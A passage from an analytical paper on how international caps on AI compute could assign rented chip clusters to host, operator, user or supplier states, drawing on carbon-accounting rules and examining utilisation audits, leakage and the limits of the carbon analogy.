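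The scale also differs, because Baker and colleagues deal with the use of thousands of chips for several months, whereas the draft treaty would monitor clusters of 17 chips. The evidence that such monitoring can work is considerably better at the larger scale than at the smaller one.

### What the trade statistics record

The International Monetary Fund's manual for balance of payments statistics classifies cloud services as computer services and records an export when a resident of one economy sells them to a resident of another. Under this residence principle, the location of the chips matters only if the company selling the service is resident there.

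If a Norwegian subsidiary of Nscale rents the Glomfjord chips to Spring, Norway exports a service to Singapore. If the British parent signs the contract and pays the subsidiary for hosting, Norway exports to Britain and Britain exports to Singapore. The same computation then appears in two countries' gross exports, though subtracting Britain's import removes the duplication. China appears in the trade statistics only if ByteDance pays Spring for the service. Like input-output tables, these statistics measure money, so they would show less trade if rental prices fell.

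### Which state each instrument charges

| Instrument | What it limits or records | State it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, country caps (never enforced) | Chips imported under ordinary licences | Host |
| Diffusion Rule, universal status (never enforced) | Where a company puts its chips | None; counts against the company, by host country |
| January 2026 rule | Chips shipped to China | Host |
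| November 2026 rule, remote access | Large rentals at one data centre | User, by the parent's headquarters |
| November 2026 rule, five countries | Chip imports without a licence | Host, unless the buyer is American |
| Remote Access Security Act | For BIS to decide | Open |
| Draft agreement, clusters | Unmonitored clusters | Host |
| Draft agreement, training | Large training runs | Any state with jurisdiction |
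| IMF manual | Payments for services | Seller's and buyer's states of residence |

No rule or proposal in the table counts compute against the supplier state, although US rules work only because the United States is a supplier. The United States can set a condition in Norway because Nvidia's chips remain subject to US law after export.

The US rules also count only the compute that concerns the US government. If a German carmaker rented all of Glomfjord, no US limit would apply to the lease, and the draft treaty would register the cluster without deducting it from anyone's allowance. A compute cap would have to assign the leased compute to Norway, Britain or Germany, or divide it among them.

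## What would each carbon accounting rule do to a rented AI cluster?

Suppose state H has 10,000 AI chips of its own, state O has 400,000 at home and state U has 150,000 at home. Another 100,000 are in H, in a cluster owned by a cloud company from O. The company rents 70,000 of them to a developer from U and 30,000 to a developer from O. These 660,000 chips, all H100s, are the only AI chips in the world. The table gives the accounts in thousands of chips.

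| Rule | H (host) | O (operator) | U (user) | Outside these three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | 110 | 400 | 150 | 0 |
| Operator | 10 | 500 | 150 | 0 |
| User | 10 | 430 | 220 | 0 |
| Split equally between host and user | 60 | 415 | 185 | 0 |
| International pool | 10 | 400 | 150 | 100 in the pool |
| Supplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 660 in the chip-making state |

Under the equal split, H is assigned half the cluster (50), U half of what its developer rents (35) and O half of what its developer rents (15). The pool treats rented chips like fuel for international ships and aircraft, and the supplier rule treats chips like oil under extraction-based accounting.

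If U has a cap of 200, it exceeds the cap only under the user rule, and its companies would have to give up 20. Under the equal split, they could rent another 30 before reaching the cap. Under the other four rules, they could rent any number of chips abroad because none would count toward U's cap.

Similarly, for the other two states, a cap of 100 on H would bind only under the territorial rule, and a cap of 450 on O would bind only under the operator rule. The choice of rule therefore determines which government has to act.

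### When states choose their own rules

If each state uses the rule that suits it best, H reports 10 because it neither owns nor uses the foreign cluster. O reports 400 and U reports 150 because the cluster is outside their territory. The total is 560, which omits the cluster's 100,000 chips. Under a world limit of 660, the three governments could build another 100,000 chips and still appear to comply.

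If every state counts all the chips it has any link to, H reports 110, O reports 500 and U reports 220, for a total of 830. The 70,000 chips that U's developer rents appear three times, and the other 30,000 appear twice.

Overcounting also multiplies reductions. If the cloud company scraps the 70,000 chips, all three accounts fall by 70,000. Each state could then install 70,000 new chips at home and only return its account to its earlier level, but the world total would be 140,000 chips higher than before the scrapping.

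### Paired entries for a lease

States could keep territorial accounts and use paired entries to move rented chips to the renter's state.

| Thousands of chips | H | O | U | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial account | 110 | 400 | 150 | 660 |
| Lease to O's developer | −30 | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Lease to U's developer | −70 | 0 | +70 | 0 |
| User account | 10 | 430 | 220 | 660 |

H subtracts the chips it leases to U, and U adds them. This is the reverse of a traded emission cut, where the seller adds and the buyer subtracts, because H is passing on chips rather than a reduction. If H subtracts its 70 but U never adds them, the total falls to 590. If U adds them and H does not subtract them, the total rises to 730. A sensible safeguard would be to let H subtract a lease only after U has confirmed it. Until then the chips would stay in H's account, so H's government would have a reason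 to make the cloud company name its customers.

For each lease, H would have to send U the following:

- an identifier for the cluster, and the type and number of chips
- the dates of the lease, and the chip-hours if the cap limits use
- the renter's legal name and parent company

U would have to confirm that the renter is one of its companies and report any chips the renter has sublet.

Neither government has most of this information, but the cloud company does. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what providers already record. Billing data include the hardware a customer requests and how many hours the customer uses it, and customers can hardly alter these data. However, much of the information about the customer's identity can be faked. H could therefore be fairly sure that 70,000 chips were on lease, but less sure that they belonged in U's account.

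*Beyond Training* (2026) describes some cloud services that promise to keep data and audit logs within one jurisdiction. For these services, H and U would probably have to exchange totals for each customer instead of the logs, and let auditors examine the logs on site.

The states must also agree on how to treat short leases. If they count chips only on 31 December, U's developer could end its lease on the 30th and renew it in January. Averaging the daily count over the year prevents this. A lease of 70,000 chips for half the year then adds 35,000 to U's account, for a total of 185,000. Providers should have the data for this, since they bill some customers by the second and others by the month.

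### Calculating what a customer used

Enforcing a cap on use requires knowing how much computation each customer's chips performed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes audits in which the cloud provider calculates this for every large customer with the usual formula: peak speed × utilisation (the share of the peak achieved) × active time × number of chips. At 40% utilisation, 70,000 H100s running for a year perform about 8.7 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, and at 20% they perform half as many.

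The provider knows the number of chips and the hours, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilisation is much harder to establish. Baker and colleagues say it can range from below 1% to about 90%, and they see no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements.

Even Nvidia has had trouble measuring utilisation on its own clusters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal review that found average utilisation of about 20% in training, against the 35–50% that engineers consider healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported a figure. For one job on 288 chips, the software used the wrong formula for that type of model and reported 54%, while counters built into the chips showed 26%.

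The definition of utilisation also matters. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found on a university cluster that Nvidia's standard monitoring tool can show 100% utilisation when only one of a chip's 108 processor units is working. A provider that put this figure into the formula could overstate a customer's use many times over.

Chip counters are a better basis. Pedersen and colleagues estimate utilisation by multiplying the share of time that a chip's matrix units are busy by its clock speed relative to the maximum. In controlled tests, the estimate was within three percentage points of the true value. It matched less closely on 608 real training jobs, with a correlation of 0.78, though some of the mismatch came from errors in the jobs' reported figures.

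The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) already offer the same formula to companies that need to know whether a model's training compute exceeds a legal threshold. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. This is reasonable when models differ in size by factors of ten or more, but it would be far too loose for a national cap. If U's true use equalled that of 220,000 fully booked chips, U could report 170,000, which is within the margin and below the cap of 200,000.

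The European Commission also lets companies leave out model evaluations and failed experiments, so a state could not find its total use by adding up these reports. All operations count equally, whatever their precision. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switched to 8-bit could use up its operations allowance about twice as fast on the same chips.

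Counting chip-hours avoids most of these problems. Baker and colleagues note that chip-hours are the industry's standard billing unit and that inspectors could check them with electricity meters on the servers. U's developer would be assigned 613 million chip-hours a year. The disadvantage is that the count ignores how efficiently the chips are used, so a developer that doubled its utilisation would get twice the computation from the same number of chip-hours.

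### What an audit could check

In Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the provider adds up each customer's jobs from its allocation logs, compares the total with the hours it billed, and reports to the regulator or an accredited auditor twice a year. If nobody measured utilisation, the provider can apply a default figure to the billed hours or estimate the computation from power use.

These checks depend on seeing all of a customer's leases. U's developer could rent 7,000 chips from each of ten providers, and each provider's records would be correct but show only a tenth of the total. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Heim and colleagues add that providers should record a customer's rate of computation as well as its total. A developer that splits a training run among providers, using one after another, may stay below a limit on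 total operations at each, but its rate of computation would still reveal the scale of the work.

An auditor can also check whether the declared jobs account for all the chip-hours. Baker and colleagues describe a method that divides the declared operations by the number an efficient user would perform per chip-hour. Suppose U's developer ran its chips at 20% utilisation and honestly declares 4.4 × 10^26 operations. If the auditor assumes 50% utilisation, the declared jobs account for only 245 million of the 613 million chip-hours, and the other 60% looks like hidden work.

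Assuming a lower utilisation would remove the false alarm but allow cheating. A developer that secretly reaches 40% when the auditor assumes 20% can hide half its work. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the chips' power use over time fits the declared jobs, or helping honest users become more efficient. Neither would be necessary if the cap counted chip-hours and didn't restrict what the chips were used for.

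### Who is charged for idle chips?

Under a capacity cap, the territorial and operator rules count a chip whether or not it is running. The user rule needs an extra provision for chips that nobody rents. If U's developer gives back 20,000 chips and nobody else rents them, the user accounts are 10, 430 and 200, which add up to 640. The 20,000 working chips are in no account, though someone could rent them the next day.

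Paired entries solve this problem if states start from the territorial account. H subtracts only chips that another state has confirmed, so the 20,000 unrented ones stay with H, which reports 30. Assigning them to O, the operator's state, would also be reasonable, because the cloud company decides how hard to look for customers. But H already has the chips in its register and would need no further information from O.

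Chips that a customer has reserved but isn't using should count against the customer's state, since nobody else can use them. Counting compute by booked hours does this automatically and discourages developers from holding chips they don't need.

A cap on operations would not count these chips. A cap on active hours would need a definition of "idle", such as the one in *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026), which treats a machine as idle after 30 minutes below 5% utilisation. A developer could keep its reservation on an unused machine by running a trivial program every 20 minutes, or get a working machine counted as idle by keeping a slow job at 4%.

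### The rules against the four tests

A good rule counts every chip exactly once and assigns it to a state that can measure it and act on it.

| Rule | Can chips escape? | Can states count them twice? | Can the state measure them? | Can the state control them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Only hidden ones | No | Yes, by inspection | Yes, it can shut the site |
| Operator | If the owner is unknown | If owner and operator differ | Mostly, from company records | Partly, through the company |
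| User | If unrented, or rented through a front | If the renter sublets | Only with the provider's records | It can end the lease, but the chips remain |
| Equal split | Half of each chip, if the renter is hidden | If H and U use different figures | Only if both have the records | Yes, but each answers for half |
| Pool | Yes, from every national cap | No | Yes, if leases are clearly foreign or domestic | Nobody has to |
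| Supplier | Only unrecorded production | Not if one stage of production counts | Yes, from sales | Only before delivery |

The territorial rule does best overall. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, as well as estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal. They rate customer identity checks and audits of use as only moderately effective. These ratings are their own judgement, and inspections can fail. In 2026, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had shown inspectors non-working replica servers with the right serial numbers.

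Small sites are also easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. The foreign cluster in H would be easy to find, but H's own chips would be at the limit of detection even if they were all at one site.

At present, outsiders know more about who owns chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a particular company but only 15% to identified facilities. This favours the operator rule less than it seems to, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, while a government can require every data centre in its territory to register.

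The operator rule also depends on the definition of an operator. Richardson and colleagues counted a company if it either ran the data centre or provided the cloud service, so two companies from different states could qualify at the same site. Suppose the cloud company from O transferred its cluster to a subsidiary in H. The residence principle would move all 100,000 chips into H's account, but counting by the parent's headquarters would keep them in O's.

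Only the user rule counts all the chips that U's companies rent abroad toward U's account (the equal split counts half), but it needs the information that is hardest to get. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates for just five leading developers. If U's developer rented through an independent front company in H, the accounts would become 80, 430 and 150, and U would be within its cap again. Treaty drafters have so far given this little attention. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations and five include reports on use, but only two require cloud providers to check who their customers are.

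An equal split gives both H and U a reason to care about the cluster, but it requires both sets of records. The pool is worse, because U could shrink its own account by selling 50,000 of its home chips to the cloud company, which would move them to H and rent them back to U. U would then report 100, and the pool would hold 150. A separate cap on the pool would stop it growing, but governments would still have to decide who could use it.

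The supplier rule is probably the easiest to apply, since few companies can make advanced chips. But it can't limit U in particular. If the chip-making state had a cap of 700, it could make another 40,000 chips and sell them all to U.

### Capping capacity or capping use

The territorial, operator and supplier rules suit a cap on capacity because they need only a count of chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on the compute someone owns requires declarations of ownership and a search for hidden clusters, but no checks on what the chips are doing. The same is true of a cap on the compute a state hosts.

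The user rule is better suited to a cap on use, because a renter controls chips only for the length of its lease. Chip-hours are the most practical unit for such a cap, and counting only leases above a minimum size would keep their number manageable. A host could also cap use by metering the power of every cluster in its territory, but it would have to decide which customers to turn away.

States could also combine the two kinds of cap. H might promise to host no more than 120,000 chips, and U to use no more than 200,000 chip-years of computation a year, at home and abroad combined. The 70,000 rented chips would count in both H's capacity account and U's use account. This would not be double counting as long as nobody added the two accounts together or let a state trade room under one cap for room under the other.

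## Where does the comparison between carbon and compute fail?

Several writers have compared compute with carbon, but no published work appears to test the climate regime's national accounting rules on compute. The closest, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026), proposes tradable permits for large training runs. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes allowances for the operations that models perform when they answer requests. Both schemes limit companies, so neither has to decide whether to attribute compute to the state that hosts it or the state where it is used. Hawkins and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Training*, distinguish the territory where compute is located from the nationalities of its provider and chip vendor, but they treat these as levels of sovereignty rather than entries in an account.

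We therefore have to reconstruct the argument from carbon to compute, and our tests of it below rely on reasoning rather than findings. The argument might run as follows.

1. A unit does the same harm wherever it occurs, so the choice of which state counts it is a convention.
2. The unit is a by-product that states would gladly have less of.
3. Governments can estimate each state's amount from ordinary records.
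4. The activity moves slowly enough for yearly accounts to follow it.
5. Units add up evenly, so missing a tenth of them weakens a cap by about a tenth.
6. A unit means the same thing every year.
7. Each unit serves a consumer whom the accounts can in principle find.
8. Therefore the rules that worked for carbon should work for compute, and the rules that failed should fail again.

All seven premises are roughly true of carbon dioxide, but most are doubtful for compute, and one is false in a way that makes accounting easier.

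### Where the chips stand

Climate negotiators could choose an accounting rule for its data needs or its fairness because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the atmosphere whichever country it is assigned to. A chip's location matters because the host state can inspect a cluster, cut its power or, in a crisis, seize and use it. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If European developers rented a quarter of the chips in the United States, an account by user would assign those chips to Europe, and its readers would underestimate what the US government could shut down or take over. Moving a tonne from China's account to Germany's hides no such power, since neither government can do anything with a tonne that is already in the air.

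Territory matters for carbon too, because a government can close its own steelworks but not a foreign one. Hosting the chips also doesn't give a state full control, since the renter may have copied its results abroad by the time the state acts. The difference is therefore one of degree, but it makes the case for attributing compute to the host state stronger than the equivalent case for carbon.

### By-products and things that states want

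Carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product, but computation is what the customer pays for. A government can replace a coal plant with wind turbines and keep the electricity without the emissions, while compute has no such substitute. Many governments also see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues note. Cheating on a carbon limit saves a state some money, but cheating on a compute limit may also help it gain on every rival that complies.

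This changes how states are likely to behave before and during an agreement. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. They might also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Such a refusal would be a problem even if the data centres held nothing forbidden, because rivals could not confirm it.

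Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm". The same number of operations can train a model that reads X-rays or one that breaks into computers. The proposed remedy is to weight permits by risk. A run of 10^26 operations might need permits for half that amount if independent evaluators judged the developer's safeguards strong, or twice that amount if they judged them weak. Climate inventories also weight methane and other gases, but those weights come from physics and are the same for every country. A risk weight depends on judgement, and each government would have a reason to rate its own companies as safe.

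The best defence of the comparison is that some compute is waste, much as emissions are. Bornstein and Bedi want to reward companies that produce the same answers with fewer operations. That makes sense for saving electricity, but it doesn't help much to limit what AI can do, since a company that halves the operations per answer can produce twice as many answers with the same compute.

### Counting objects instead of estimating a flow

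Inventory compilers have to estimate emissions because they can't follow each tonne, but an inspector can count chips one by one because they are manufactured objects that last for years. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* lists four features that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms: large clusters are detectable, governments can keep users from accessing hardware, hardware performance is easy to measure, and few companies supply the hardware. Components also have few suppliers, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

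A compute account could start from factory records, so it could have far less uncertainty than even a good carbon inventory. Nuclear material may be a better model than carbon for this part of the work, since inspectors also track it as a stock with military value. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which GovAI has summarised, has an appendix on the analogy with uranium.

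The advantage is greatest at the factory gate, because chips can disappear after they leave it. Stewart reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Small sites are hard to find, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size, but a site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Whether a few missing containers of chips matter depends on how much someone could do with them.

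### How quickly things can move

Leakage under a carbon cap is limited partly because heavy industry is slow to move. The table compares a steelworks with the parts of the AI industry that might leave a capped state. The first three times listed are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| What moves | Time needed | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Steelworks | Several years | Building a new plant, while the old one may have decades of life left |
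| Data centre | One to three years, or a few months for the chips alone | Power supply, construction, export licences |
| Rental contract | Minutes to weeks | Finding free chips elsewhere |
| Trained model | About two hours | The speed of the internet connection |

The last figure is for sending about 1 terabyte, which Barnett gives as the size of the best openly available models, over a 1 gigabit per second connection.

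*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that a tax on data centres would encourage companies to train and run models in lower-tax jurisdictions. To limit this leakage, it suggests taxing consumption as well, because consumers are harder to relocate. This is probably true of people who chat with a model at home, but less so of developers, which can sign a lease for compute through a company in another jurisdiction. Free capacity still limits where they can lease, since a developer that needs 100,000 chips at once won't find them in most countries.

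Compute accounts would also go out of date faster than carbon accounts. World carbon emissions change by a percent or so in a normal year, so a two-year-old inventory is still a decent guide. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a two-year-old account would show only about 9% of current capacity.

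### Why a small leak could defeat a compute cap

If a carbon cap cuts domestic emissions by 20 million tonnes and 10% of the cut leaks abroad, global emissions still fall by 18 million tonnes. The cap delivers 90% of its intended benefit. The climate also has thresholds, such as the loss of ice sheets, but 2 million tonnes will not determine whether the world crosses one.

Suppose governments agree that nobody may train a more capable model, and they bring all but a tenth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 under control. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 for its research, training and services combined. If one company got all the uncontrolled chips, it would therefore have about as much compute as a leading developer, and the cap might achieve very little.

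Much smaller leaks could matter, because recent models have needed less compute than most outsiders assumed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. The table shows how long the chips in different leaks would take to perform each of these numbers of operations, running at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

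| Share of 20 million that escapes | Chips | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000,000 | 35 hours | 7 days |
| 1% | 200,000 | 15 days | 73 days |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 5 months | 2 years |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 4 years | 20 years |

The training times are too short for the largest leaks, since nobody could run 2 million chips on one job this efficiently. Developers also spend a lot of compute on experiments beyond the final training run, and a secret project would need skilled researchers. Even so, 20,000 chips are a thousandth of the total, and no carbon inventory is that accurate.

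The leak does this much damage only if it is concentrated. Two million chips in two million desktop computers would be much less worrying than the same chips in one building. Distributed training could change this, because it lets separate sites work on one model and exchange their results over ordinary networks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect the technique to let many data centres act as one, and give a 5,000-chip site as an example of one that could contribute to a large covert run. They suggest limiting the bandwidth between sites. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only a slow one to the outside, enough to send text to users but not the much larger updates that training requires. Barnett observes that both frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods for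 distributed training.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the cap. If governments wanted to slow the growth of AI's electricity use, or of the total work AI does, a 10% leak would lose them about 10% of the benefit, as with carbon. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives another reason to count every operation. Because models now also improve by using more compute while they answer, it predicts that some rules will have to cover all the compute used in a model's development and deployment. Inspectors would then need to know more about what each chip was doing. A cap on total compute would be closer to a carbon cap, but people have mostly argued for compute caps as a way to prevent particular models from existing, and for that purpose the harm from a leak isn't proportional to its size.

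### A tonne stays a tonne

A tonne of carbon dioxide has about the same warming effect from one year to the next, but an operation yields more capability over time as developers find better algorithms and training data. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls, though estimates of how fast vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimates it falls by a factor of two to six a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of ten a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty.

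Differences in how fast the compute requirement falls have large effects over a few years. If it falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. If it falls tenfold a year, the same model will take 10^23. Sixteen H100s, which the draft agreement would leave unmonitored, could perform 10^23 operations in about six months. A government could comply with a fixed limit for those three years while its companies trained far more capable models each year.

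The efficiency of chips in use changes too. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a state's chips were typical and its account stayed level in H100-equivalents, it could have been running nearly 80% more agents by the end of the year.

Supporters of a cap can reasonably reply that efficiency gains may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. In one of the paper's comparisons, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, a cap that stopped training runs from growing would also slow the efficiency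 gains that could undermine it.

The evidence for this is thin because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23. Recent experience also counts against relying on it. McCandlish attributes much of the latest progress to algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't get much bigger. Epoch AI had already noted a year of improvement without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely cause.

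A cap could also tighten on a schedule, as the EU ETS does. Anthropic has moved in this direction on domestic regulation, lowering the threshold it supports for rules on large developers from 10^26 operations to 10^25 in June 2026. But legislators can set a carbon cap's path a decade ahead because they know how much warming a tonne will cause in 2035. Negotiators would have to reopen a compute limit repeatedly, since nobody knows what capabilities 10^25 operations will yield in 2029. Each cut would also hurt states with less advanced algorithms more.

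Another possibility is to limit something closer to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan sees several drawbacks to loss as a limit, and loss doesn't account for the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Loss is also a property of an individual model, so a limit on it would leave no quantity to add up by country.

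### Who consumes a trained model?

Trained models are the biggest problem for the comparison. When a steelworks emits 2 tonnes of CO2 to make a tonne of steel, that steel goes into one car, which one driver buys. A trained model can serve any number of users in any number of countries without any more training compute.

Suppose a developer in state T spends 10^26 operations training a model and then publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Use of the model is split equally among 100 states, including T. The table shows four ways to account for the training run.

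| Method | State T | Each of the other 99 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By territory | 10^26 | 0 | 10^26 |
| By payment | 10^26 | 0 | 10^26 |
| By share of use | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| In full to every state that uses it | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^28 |

Input-output models trace payments. Nobody pays for the download, so the whole run is still attributed to T, presumably as an investment by the developer. Consumption accounting then gives the same result as territorial accounting, even though 99% of the use is abroad.

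Dividing the run by use is closer to what consumption accounting is meant to do, but nobody has the data on use, because one download can lead to thousands of copies on private servers. The shares would also keep changing after governments had finalized their accounts. If ten states use the model equally in the first year, each is assigned 10^25 of the run's 10^26 operations. When the other 90 start using it, each state's share should be 10^24, so the first ten were assigned ten times too much. The accounts would then show a hundred shares that each just comply with the draft agreement's ban, even though the run itself was a hundred times over the limit.

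The incentive behind consumption accounting would be missing even with perfect data. If Britain buys fewer cars, steelworks make less steel, but if it stops using T's model, the training run is as large as before and Britain's share of it passes to the other 99 states. A boycott might make the developer less keen to train the next model, but a developer that gives its models away has less to lose from a boycott.

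Attributing the full run to each of the hundred states does not work as accounting, because it counts the run a hundred times. In one respect, though, it is the most accurate of the four methods, since each state has the whole model rather than a hundredth of it.

One could reply that only consumption accounting fails here. The training run took place on particular chips in T, so a territorial account can record it. If the developer had kept the model private and sold access, it could also have divided the training operations among its sales, as a drug company spreads the cost of research. Answers are easier to attribute than training, since each one uses a definite amount of compute for a particular customer. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a typical request to a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. At 2.5 billion requests a day, their figure for OpenAI,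 that comes to about 7 × 10^26 operations a year, more than most of this year's Claude models took to train. Governments could assign all of this compute to the customers' states if the provider shared its records.

This reply makes the arithmetic work, but the accounts would still miss what the cap was supposed to limit. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. Once the weights are public, a state with no entry for training can have the same abilities as T. Those abilities can be serious. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

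Copying doesn't even require the original weights. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's output. Epoch AI gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a company could use 3 × 10^24 operations to get most of the capabilities that T's developer got with 10^26. An input-output model could be used to try to trace the other 97% of the compute back to T, but only if somebody had paid for T's output.

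A state that emits 10 million tonnes too much can emit 10 million less the next year, and the atmosphere ends up much the same. This remedy, which carbon accounting assumes, isn't available for compute. If a state exceeds its compute limit to train a dangerous model, the model will still exist even if the state leaves its chips idle for the whole of the following year. Keeping the model secret doesn't dependably solve the problem, because training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Barnett calls proof that a developer has deleted them all "an unsolved problem". Yearly accounts would reveal the breach only after the model had been trained, so inspectors would have to detect the training run while it was still in progress.
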